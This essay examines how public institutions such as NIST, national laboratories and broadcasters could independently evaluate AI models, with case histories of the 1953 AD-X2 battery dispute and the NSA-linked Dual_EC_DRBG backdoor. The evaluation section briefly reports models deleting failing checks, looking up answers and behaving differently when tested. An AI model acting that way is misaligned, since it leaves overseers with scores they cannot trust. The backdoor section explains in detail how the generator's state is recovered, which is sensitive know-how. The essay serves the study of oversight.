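# Public-interest institutions as builders of AI evaluation and verification tools

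## What an independent evaluator of AI needs

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how reliable it is, or what harm it could cause. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, governments use the results to judge risk, and customers use them to choose products. Most of this testing happens inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which those companies largely decide what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays for it, and which results become public. Outside testers mostly work at the developers' invitation.

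Government measurement laboratories, publicly funded research sites, broadcasters and standards committees have between them tested batteries, face recognition software and audio formats, and examined signs of secret nuclear tests. Whether such institutions could also evaluate AI depends on what the work requires.

### How an evaluation works

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, sets out the steps for testing a model in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). To find out how well a model answers graduate-level science questions, for example, a tester first writes down exactly which ability the test should measure, then chooses test items that cover it. Many testers use a benchmark, a ready-made set of items with a scoring rule. The tester then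 writes a protocol that specifies how to word the prompts, which settings to run the model under, and how many attempts to allow per item. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to score. For essays, the tester writes a marking scheme and often has a second language model apply it, after checking a sample of its marks against those of human graders.

A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better one, so testers spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. They risk tuning the set-up to the same items that produce the final score. The network therefore suggests using two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, held back from tuning, for the final run.

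An evaluation can still give misleading results. The test items may have leaked into the model's training data. The model may look up the answers online, or delete a failing check instead of fixing the code. It may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. Average scores don't reveal these problems, so an evaluator needs complete logs and people to read them.

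### Access to the model

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also gives the tester some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers all the model's internal activity and its gradients, the signals used to train it.

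The depth of an evaluator's access matters because prompts cover only a tiny share of the inputs a model could meet, so black-box results depend on the tester's ingenuity. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can estimate directly how often it would give a dangerous answer, and one who can train it further can bring out abilities that its refusals conceal. Developers have a reason to withhold the probabilities, since an outsider can use them to work out parts of a model's design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the company's own test results. Outsiders seldom get this, and developers decide whether to grant even ordinary access.

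Evaluators also need enough time with a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. Testers gave similar accounts a year later in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): some had days where they used to have weeks, and researchers often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings have already arisen.

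### Money, staff and time

Evaluations became much more expensive when evaluators began testing agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one academic project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks with a single attempt at each. Eight attempts would have cost roughly $320,000. Repeated attempts are needed because an agent's success rate on one benchmark can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the scoring requires consistent success over eight. The cost of testing also depends on the model, ranging from about $43 to $3,272 on the earth-science benchmark in *EarthVerse* (2026).

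In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier said that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Cottier argued that this is worth spending because any given ability soon gets much cheaper to run, so an expensive test today shows what large numbers of people will be able to use before long. The expense is minor for a company that spends $50 million or more on training a model, but significant for a university group or a newspaper.

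Staff time is harder to buy. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can finish half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind one such estimate. Testers launch six runs for each task, about 1,000 in all, which in theory should take a day. In practice the job takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR had already paid professionals with an average of five years' experience to do most of the tasks, to establish the human times. The tests also become outdated. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because its current tasks cannot measure that far.

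### Evaluation and verification

An evaluator measures how a system performs. A verifier checks whether a claim is true without relying on the word of whoever made it. The two roles overlap, since running an evaluation is one way to check a developer's claim that its model refuses to help with weapons. But testing a model's abilities cannot verify many other claims, such as that the model on sale is the one the testers saw, that a photograph came from a particular camera, or that a country has not exploded a nuclear device.

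The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm evaluations or claims". The value of a confirmation depends on what the outsider could see. METR once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful but still relies on the company's word. Kalkar and colleagues propose that verifiers state which version, use and conditions a finding covers, and start again when the developer changes the model. They would also let verifiers report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

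### Four kinds of institution

Metrology is the science of measurement. A metrology institute keeps a country's reference standards for units such as the volt, calibrates other people's instruments and organises comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same sample. The American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the British one is the National Physical Laboratory. These institutes have little power to compel anyone, and depend on other laboratories trusting their measurements.

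National laboratories are large, government-funded research sites, often founded for nuclear weapons work. The US Department of Energy has seventeen, and contractors, including universities, run all but one. The laboratories have supercomputers and staff with security clearances, which matter for testing whether a model can produce secret information.

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical specifications, usually by consensus in committees whose members come largely from the interested companies. ISO standards are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them.

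Public broadcasters such as the BBC make programmes under a public mandate. They are funded by a licence fee or taxes, and their rules should keep ministers out of editorial decisions. Their engineers have long had to judge transmission systems before committing to them, and their journalists can tell whether a statement about the news is right.

### Why the market may supply too little testing

A magazine can buy a washing machine to test it, but an evaluator cannot buy an unreleased AI model, so the developer decides whether the test happens. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as a credence good, meaning that customers cannot directly assess its quality. It also points out that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the companies they test pay them.

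Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, add an argument about incentives. A good benchmark, once it serves as a public standard, is a public good: one group's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can keep out those who did not pay. Regulators, customers and rival researchers all benefit from work that somebody else financed. In their model, I is the money spent on keeping a benchmark valid, B the validity it buys, V(B) the value of that validity to everyone who relies on the scores, and C(I) the cost. Society does best by spending until one more dollar brings just a dollar's worth of benefit:

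V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer collects only a fraction α of the value, with α between 0 and 1, and stops where

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left-hand side is now smaller at every level of spending, so the producer stops spending sooner. As a hypothetical example, if a $400,000 overhaul of a benchmark would be worth $1 million to its users in total, but the producer could recover only a tenth of that, it would not do the overhaul.

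An evaluator also has to keep paying for new test items. An item separates strong models from weaker ones only while its difficulty is near the limit of what current models can do. As models improve, the easier items stop being useful for comparing them, and leaks into training data spoil others. Replacements have to be harder, and few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang support this last point with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The premium over ordinary pay was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. However, micro1 has an interest in the scarcity of such experts. The data also show what the work costs, but Esposito and Zhang concede that they do not show its value to society.

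The economic argument seems broadly right to me, but the size of the shortfall is unknown because nobody has measured α. A producer could also avoid the free-rider problem by keeping the test private and selling the reports, but the most likely buyer would be the developer, which would bring back the conflict of interest that Dave and colleagues describe. The case for public money also leaves open who should spend it. Esposito and Zhang favour publicly funded institutes modelled on NIST or the National Physical Laboratory, with legal protection from the companies whose systems they test.

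They also argue for that protection because, when scores affect sales or regulation, a company gains by steering a benchmark towards what its own model does well. It can do this without falsifying anything, simply by choosing which abilities to include. They propose keeping the live test items secret and publishing everything about the procedure, including who governs the benchmark, who writes the items and how they check for leaks. In a simulated market that Dave and colleagues built, private items narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is weak evidence about real companies, but the result is a reason to ask who chose the secret items.

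### What independence consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions that an outside evaluator must meet to be independent. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must have the capacity to run tests and repeat them. Their institution must also last long enough to follow a system over time. An evaluator can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a team may be free to publish its results but later lose its computers.

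Adan and colleagues also separate two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to read the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing, data, money and model access the test runs on. They further divide design authority, because writing the rules of an evaluation carries more weight than contributing questions to someone else's. Combining the two kinds of control gives four positions.

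| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the design** | Runs its own tests, within the limits of its budget | Has its own test, but needs another party's permission or resources to run it |
| **Does not control the design** | Runs tests that others wrote | Supplies data or labour to other people's tests |

A university group that writes an excellent test and runs it on free credits from a developer sits at the top right. More credits would not change its position, since the developer could still withdraw them. Adan and colleagues applied the scheme to African evaluation projects and to joint tests by government institutes, and found that design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, because the ability to run and repeat tests is one of the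 conditions. They also count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts. That is generous, since grants end too, and the third condition has to account for this.

Their definition covers governments less fully. It includes a ministry as a supplier of money or computers, but the power to dismiss an institute's director is a separate form of influence, and for public bodies it may matter most.

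### Capture and its four routes

Capture occurs when a body's work shifts towards the interests of those it assesses, takes money from or answers to. The idea comes from the study of regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and have it run mainly for their benefit. A few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it.

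Writers after Stigler often inferred capture from any outcome that suited an industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the editors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should instead say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for the change. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation as it stands, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. By their three-part test, a developer's payment to its tester is evidence of exposure to capture but far from proof of it. Because an evaluator makes no rules, capture would show up in narrower tests, softer reports or long delays in publishing.

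The most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence is money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger when AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

Developers can compromise an evaluator's independence by controlling access to their models, even without paying the evaluator. A tester who needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Adan and colleagues take this point from the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who described how dependence on industry resources discourages awkward findings even when nobody censors them.

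A publicly funded evaluator does not depend on AI developers for money, but it answers to politicians. A government can cut its budget, replace its head, change its mission or leave its reports unpublished, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the developers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the body overseeing AI verifiers from political shifts and from government funding restrictions and salary caps.

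Capture is hardest to see when it comes through reliance on outside expertise. Qualified AI evaluators are few, and many share employers, friends and assumptions with the people whose systems they test. A public body without its own experts has to rely on these evaluators, and may end up testing only for the dangers they already worry about. This can happen without anyone intending it, so it fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. However, their volume includes a chapter by the legal scholar James Kwak on "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook through status and social ties.

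### Five questions

Most of these conditions leave traces in statutes, contracts, budgets and publication records. For any institution, whether a measurement bureau in 1953 or an AI testing unit in 2026, five questions bring them out:

- Who designs the test? The answer covers the choice of what to leave out, and whether the designers came from the companies under test.
- Who controls access to the thing tested? A body that can buy the product in a shop stands in a different position from one that has to ask the manufacturer.
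- Who pays, and can the payer stop before the work is finished?
- Who decides what to publish, and when? Keeping test items secret is compatible with independence; letting the tested party veto the findings is not.
- Who can dismiss the head or close the body, and does that take a law or only a letter?

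## The US National Bureau of Standards and the AD-X2 battery additive

In March 1953 the US Secretary of Commerce forced out the physicist Allen Astin as director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory and the forerunner of NIST. The Secretary asked for his resignation, which required no law or hearing. The dispute concerned Battery AD-X2, a powder for car batteries that the Bureau had tested and found useless. Astin was permanently reinstated by August. The seller continued to sell AD-X2, and the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

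### The powder and the rule about brands

A lead-acid battery produces current by turning the material on its plates into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the reaction. If a discharged battery stands for months, the fine sulfate crystals grow into a hard mass that resists charging. Mechanics called such batteries "sulfated". A slow charge, repeated if necessary, can often restore one without any additive.

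Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator who ran a company in Oakland, California, claimed that AD-X2 would restore about 70% of discarded sulfated batteries and lengthen the life of new ones. A packet cost $3, according to Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025). The Bureau's chemists found that the powder was roughly 47% magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and 43% sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt), and the rest was water. Other sellers had long offered these salts as battery remedies.

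The Bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919, and in 1931 it issued a circular that dismissed them as a class without naming brands. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, the Bureau rarely tested commercial products unless another government agency asked, and it gave the report only to that agency. It named brands in its own publications only with the manufacturers' consent, and it barred manufacturers from using its name in advertisements.

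The rule kept a government laboratory from favouring one company over its competitors, but it also let sellers reply that the Bureau had never tested their particular product. Ritchie made that reply from 1948 onwards and asked for a test. The Bureau refused, citing the rule and the powder's familiar ingredients.

### How the Bureau tested it

Many customers had seen a dead battery revive after they added AD-X2 and followed the instructions. The Bureau wanted to know whether such batteries would have revived without it, so its staff treated some batteries or cells, left similar ones untreated, charged them all in the same way and measured how much electricity each delivered. They tried the powder on two batteries in January 1949. They later ran more tests for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, and for the Post Office, which acts against mail fraud. Between March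 1952 and May 1953 alone, they tested 102 old batteries and 24 new ones.

The most careful round of tests came in June 1952, when Astin agreed to use a procedure that Ritchie had supplied, with some changes. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes it in detail. The Bureau obtained heavy-duty batteries that had been stored for about four years in a Navy depot. Ritchie inspected them and approved enough for 32 six-volt batteries, which the staff arranged in 16 trays of two. In ten trays, both batteries received the same treatment. In the other six, only one battery got AD-X2. Astin and one helper from outside the battery laboratory used a table of random numbers to choose which batteries to treat, and only Astin kept the key. Ritchie's observer attended.

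After about four days of charging, the staff discharged 22 of the batteries, first at 300 amperes, about what a starter motor draws, and then at lower rates. These were the average outputs in watt-hours per battery:

| Measurement | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, three treated trays against three untreated | 205.7 | 200.6 |
| Total output, five matched pairs | 211.5 | 212.3 |
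| Output at 300 amperes, same trays | 127.3 | 133.2 |
| Output at 300 amperes, same pairs | 124.5 | 131.7 |

The first row appears to favour AD-X2. To see whether chance could explain the lead, the Bureau's statisticians counted the 20 ways of dividing six trays into two groups of three. In 6 of them, the group labelled "treated" would have done at least as well as the real one did. Including equally large differences in the other direction, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large is 2 × 6/20 = 0.6.

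Comparing matched pairs was much more precise, because the two batteries in a tray tended to be good or bad together. The standard error was under 2 watt-hours, so the test would probably have detected a gain of even 2% in total output. At 300 amperes the treated batteries did slightly worse, by a statistically significant 6.6 watt-hours or so.

Nine judges, including Ritchie, also examined plates from ten batteries and could not tell which batteries had received the powder. In March 1953 the staff took the 22 discharged batteries out of storage after eight months and ran them through seven more charge-discharge cycles. They again found no significant difference in total output.

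All the batteries recovered, with or without the powder. Astin later told the Senate that if the Bureau had treated every battery, it would have reproduced what most of AD-X2's supporters reported.

### Ritchie's case

Ritchie had a real grievance. The Bureau had condemned battery additives as a class years before his product existed, and then declined to test it. George Vinal, the head of the battery section, did include AD-X2 in the January 1949 tests, but told nobody outside the Bureau. In June the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned for truth in advertising, asked for a test. Vinal replied that NBS tested commercial products only at a government agency's request, and that the FTC might make such a request if it took up the matter. Ritchie's supporters read this as a hint to start an investigation.

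The same group gave Ritchie his best evidence of collusion. Vinal had asked the group whether to revise the 1931 circular. In August 1950, with the Bureau's permission, the group named AD-X2 as ineffective in a bulletin and distributed 50,000 copies. Giving that permission broke the Bureau's own rule about brands. The NIST history concludes that the Bureau followed its policy throughout, which contradicts the history's own account. Battery makers were also pressing for action. Their trade association complained to the FTC on 10 March 1950, and twelve days later the FTC asked the Bureau for tests.

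These contacts were unwise, and they gave interested parties a say in when and how the Bureau made its views public. I see no evidence in them that anyone altered a measurement. The battery makers lobbied the FTC, but the June 1952 procedure would have made it hard for a biased technician to help them, because the people reading the meters did not know which batteries were which.

Two of the six main military sites that tried the powder reported good results, though the Bureau objected that those two sites had not shown what a slow charge alone would do. The U.S. Testing Company, a commercial laboratory, ran a 362-day field test for Ritchie. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks, whose Senate testimony appears in Physics Today's *The Astin Case*, called the test controlled and said it made the customers' reports credible.

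The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the powder at the request of staff of a Senate committee on small business, and in December 1952 it reported eight differences between treated and untreated cells. In its press release, the committee presented this as full support for Ritchie and left out a comment by an MIT team member, who could not link the effects to any benefit in normal use. The MIT team had used very weak acid, of a strength found in a battery only when it is nearly flat. The Bureau repeated the work and could confirm only one of the eight differences, smaller bubbles during charging. A plain mixture of the two salts also produced smaller bubbles, which counted against the theory that some trace ingredient made AD-X2 special.

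The Bureau's case was weaker on field testing, because it had done none itself. It cited an Army trial on 200 batteries, but Ritchie said that the Army had not followed his instructions. He made the same complaint about the June 1952 test. The two sides had agreed only in conversation to a late change in when to dilute the acid, and Ritchie then denied agreeing to it. The condition that would have triggered the change never arose in the test, but without a signed protocol Astin could not settle the dispute.

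The hardest question to answer was why customers were satisfied. Martin (2025), in *Political currents*, describes how senators asked why experienced fleet managers kept buying a useless product. Astin replied that users could not know what the powder had done without an untreated group for comparison, but he would not guess why they were satisfied. A likely explanation, which nobody tested, is that the instructions on the packet told buyers to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge slowly, which is good maintenance with or without the powder.

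### Dismissal and return

Weeks, a businessman, took charge of the Commerce Department, which included the Bureau, when the Eisenhower administration came in in January 1953. He was a director of a company that had an old battery AD-X2's sellers appeared to have revived. On 24 February the Post Office, relying partly on the Bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". It suspended the returns three days later at Weeks's request.

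On 4 March Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the Bureau, stopped it from giving the public any information on battery additives. A department official told the staff to burn their copies of a 1951 circular on the subject. The staff negotiated permission to lock the copies away instead, and a Bureau photographer copied the data behind the circular. Astin urged Weeks to have outside scientists review the work, but got no reply. On 24 March Sheaffer asked for Astin's resignation.

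Weeks explained the decision to the Senate committee on 31 March. He said the Bureau was not "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". He also argued, more fairly, that the Post Office and the FTC treated the Bureau's findings almost like a court's, and that a small company could hardly fight them.

The same morning, some 300 newspapers carried a column by Drew Pearson that linked the dismissal to the battery tests. History Today's *AD-X2* recounts that three days later, staff arriving at the Bureau found carnations at the gates in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. The American Physical Society and other scientific bodies protested. About 400 employees, more than a tenth of the workforce, threatened to resign. Defence research made up 85% of the Bureau's work, and the head of its weapons divisions warned that losing staff would set back the country's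 guided missile programme.

Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before the resignation was due to take effect, and let Astin stay for the time being. Distillations attributes the reversal to an order from Eisenhower. The NIST history, which follows the correspondence more closely, attributes it to Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences. Weeks wanted the academy to review the battery work, and Bronk refused to arrange it unless Astin remained.

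The Senate committee heard testimony from 22 to 26 June, mostly from supporters of AD-X2. Its chairman, Edward Thye, kept citing the repeat buyers, who "can't be all fools". But Harold Weber, who had led the MIT tests, testified that the tests supported no conclusion about the product's commercial value. The committee later asked the Post Office to drop the fraud order, which it did on 20 August. The next day Weeks announced that Astin would stay permanently, as the Bureau's advisory board of scientists had unanimously urged.

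Weeks therefore reinstated Astin before the academy's committee had ruled on the batteries. The committee's report came out on 13 November. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* reports that the committee found the Bureau's tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit". Ritchie called the report a whitewash that the Bureau had largely written itself. The committee did rely heavily on Bureau data, but its members included two professors of statistics who were well able to judge the methods.

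### What protected the Bureau

Good records helped the Bureau because outsiders could check how the staff had chosen, treated and measured the batteries. The Visiting Committee, an advisory board that Congress had created to report on the Bureau to the secretary, also helped. Weeks could ignore Astin's letters, but he needed eminent scientists to carry out the reviews he had promised, and the scientists set conditions. The threat of resignations worked because the staff had job offers from industry, and the military needed their work.

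The Bureau had lost the last of these protections by the end of the affair. A second review, led by Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended moving the Bureau's weapons work elsewhere. In September 1953 about 2,000 staff moved to the Army and Navy, including those whose departure the government had most feared.

The Bureau's legal position did not protect its director or its publications. Astin was a civil servant, but the president could remove directors at will. The ban on distributing the circulars was apparently never lifted. NIST is still part of the Commerce Department, and so is its AI testing centre, which also had troubles in 2026.

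The Bureau's finding did not settle the legal cases, even after Astin returned. The FTC charged Ritchie with false advertising in 1954, but its hearing examiner decided that users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dropped the case in 1956. The FTC won a later case in 1960, after Ritchie advertised AD-X2 as government-approved. Ritchie also sued the government for $2.4 million but abandoned the suit in 1961. NIST judges that he came out of the dispute stronger, while Distillations reports that his sales collapsed over the next few years.

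### Product testing afterwards

The AD-X2 dispute arose from a tiny part of the Bureau's work. Testing of all kinds took about 1% of its effort, and more than half of that went on checking cement for government buyers. Tests for regulators cost less than $25,000 a year, under 0.05% of the Bureau's programme, so it had little to gain financially from defending them.

Kelly's committee proposed that the Secretary of Commerce share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests, so that the Bureau could focus on the science. The Bureau later stopped doing these tests. The committee called the decline in basic research since 1950 "tragic" and urged the government to restore the work within two years and then expand it. It also had scientific and engineering societies appoint panels to review each part of the Bureau every year.

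The Bureau kept its rule against publicly condemning or endorsing any brand-named product, which Astin had restated to a senator in 1951. The first of the Bureau's own reports to name AD-X2, the detailed account of April 1953, was marked for release only by the Commerce Department. NIST's director approved it for public release in October 2015.

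## The NSA and the NIST standard for random numbers

In June 2006 NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards, published a guideline with four methods for generating random numbers on computers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government and helps protect the government's own. Whoever chose the method's constants could have picked ones that let them predict its output and then read messages that relied on it. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately picked such constants.

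In 1953 politicians tried to overrule the Bureau on something its staff had tested thoroughly. In this case NIST accepted the NSA's assurances without being overruled, because it lacked the expertise to check the agency's work.

### Two agencies with different jobs

NIST writes cryptographic standards for the parts of the US government that do not handle national security. Companies in many countries also build these standards into their products. The NSA benefits from strong standards when it protects American systems, and from weak ones when it intercepts other people's messages.

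The Bureau had no cryptographers when it asked for proposals for its first encryption standard in 1973, according to Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*. The NSA evaluated the submissions and pressed for a 56-bit key where the designer, IBM, wanted 64 bits. The shorter key made the standard 256 times easier to break by trying every key. However, the NSA also strengthened the design against an attack that academic researchers had not yet discovered.

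In 1987 Congress made NIST responsible for these standards and directed it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. The two agencies agreed in 1989 to review them in a joint working group, with three members from each agency, and to refer disputes to the secretaries of defense and commerce. Kostyuk and Landau think the Defense Department would almost always have won those disputes.

### How the generator works

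Encryption depends on keys, long numbers that an eavesdropper must not be able to guess. A computer can collect only a little true randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes, so a program called a pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random seed into a long series of numbers.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the general scheme. The generator keeps a secret number, its state. At each step it calculates an output from the state, then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs become secret keys, while others travel over the network unencrypted, because many security protocols begin with an exchange of public random numbers. An eavesdropper who could work back from a public output to the state could calculate all the later outputs, including the keys.

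Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives a point written sP. A computer can find sP quickly even when s is hundreds of bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

NIST published two fixed points, P and Q, for each curve. If s is the current state and x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point, the generator calculates:

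output block: r = x(sQ)

next state: s′ = x(sP)

On the smallest of the three curves in the standard, r is 256 bits long. The generator discards the first 16 bits and releases the other 240, which is 30 bytes.

### The back door

Some number d links the two points, so that P = dQ. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from P and Q, but whoever created the points could have picked d first. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the consequences at a cryptography conference in August 2007. An attacker who knows d and sees one output block can do the following:

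1. Try all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible values of the missing 16 bits.
2. For each value, use the curve's equation to look for a matching y-coordinate. About half the values have none. The correct one gives the point sQ, or its mirror image, which works equally well.
3. Multiply that point by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the x-coordinate of the result is the next state.
4. Calculate the next output from each candidate state, and keep the candidate that matches the random bytes that follow.

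For example, suppose d is 3 and the state is 5. The attacker recovers 5Q and multiplies it by 3 to get 15Q. Because P is 3Q, 15Q equals 5P, so the attacker has found 5P without learning that the state was 5.

The designers could easily have ruled this out by deriving Q from a public random seed with a one-way calculation, so that nobody could have known d.

The real d, if anyone has it, is secret, so Bernstein and colleagues, with seven other researchers, put their own P and Q into four software libraries and attacked encrypted web connections. Against one version of BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security, the attack took less than three seconds on a 16-processor cluster because the server sent a whole output block in the clear. Another version sent only 28 bytes at a time, which left 32 bits to guess instead of 16, and the attack took up to 64 minutes.

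In the 2006 version, an attacker who saw 30 bytes or fewer of output could not use the back door to track the state if the program mixed fresh data into it at each request. In March 2007 NIST added an extra update of the state, officially to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the current state. The change also made the back door work on those short outputs, although the attacker still had to guess the fresh data.

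### How it became a standard

The NSA's algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, reached NIST through an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee that wrote standards for the financial industry. NIST developed its own guideline alongside ANSI's standard, with nearly the same text. Outsiders had to pay to read ANSI's standards, and few academics took part in the committee's work. In 2003 the US delegation to ISO objected to ISO's entire draft standard on random numbers and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO adopted a standard containing the algorithm in 2005.

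John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was essentially P multiplied by a random secret number. Anyone who kept that number could calculate d. Johnson mentioned a safer way to generate Q, but added that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey later wrote that he had not seen why this mattered. In an internal draft he marked "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "the NSA guys" and others.

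NIST received two further warnings before it published the standard. The first was that the generator could contain a back door. Members of the ANSI committee knew this by 2005, and the Canadian company Certicom had applied for a patent that described the back door and ways to avoid it. The application became public in July 2006. The second warning was that the output was slightly biased, which the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed in March 2006. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his result in May. Discarding more bits from each block would have reduced the bias. It would also have made the back door impractical, because an attacker would have had far more candidates to try. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

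The NSA told the committee that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted to keep them so that devices already using them could pass NIST's validation, a check by approved laboratories that a product follows the standard. As a compromise, NIST added an appendix on how to generate other points. But it recommended against using other points, and only the original ones qualified for validation. The NSA's argument was weak, because devices can communicate without using the same points in their random number generators. NIST could have given everyone else new points without affecting any NSA device.

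After Shumow and Ferguson's talk, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* to avoid the algorithm. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. Bernstein pointed out in *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014), on the cr.yp.to blog, that between July 2008 and March 2014 NIST issued 73 validation certificates for products that included it. A certificate does not show that anyone switched it on, but the algorithm was the default in BSAFE. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made it the default.

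### What is proved and what is not

It is mathematically certain that anyone who knows d can predict the generator's output. NIST confirms that the NSA supplied the algorithm, but nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to report on an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence standards. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness found in 2007, and the NSA had privately called getting the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". Kostyuk and Landau note that the newspaper's first article did not name the algorithm but made it identifiable.

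NIST says it did not know of a back door. Donna Dodson, its chief cybersecurity adviser, said after the review that NIST still did not know whether one existed, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists*. In the same article, Richard George, a retired NSA mathematician, denied that there was one. He said that the points came from the system that generates random values for the US government, and that nobody knew the relationship between them. His account relied partly on what others had told him about the system.

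The circumstantial evidence favours a deliberate back door. The NSA suppressed discussion of a safe way to generate Q, opposed the correction of the bias and reportedly paid for the algorithm's use as a default. It would have had little reason to do any of this if it only wanted its own devices validated. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of intent before anyone alleges capture. The leaked documents partly supply that evidence, though here it concerns an intelligence agency rather than an industry.

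### The 2014 review

Within days of the newspaper reports, NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm, and in April 2014 it removed the algorithm from a revised draft of the guideline. It also asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the successor to the board of scientists that had backed Astin in 1953, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited seven experts, who wrote separate reports because the law on federal advisory committees did not let them issue a joint one. The committee published all seven with its own recommendations in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

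The experts had about two months. They did not see NIST's correspondence with the NSA, which the NSA was still reviewing for release, so they relied heavily on NIST's own account. Most of them praised NIST's candour.

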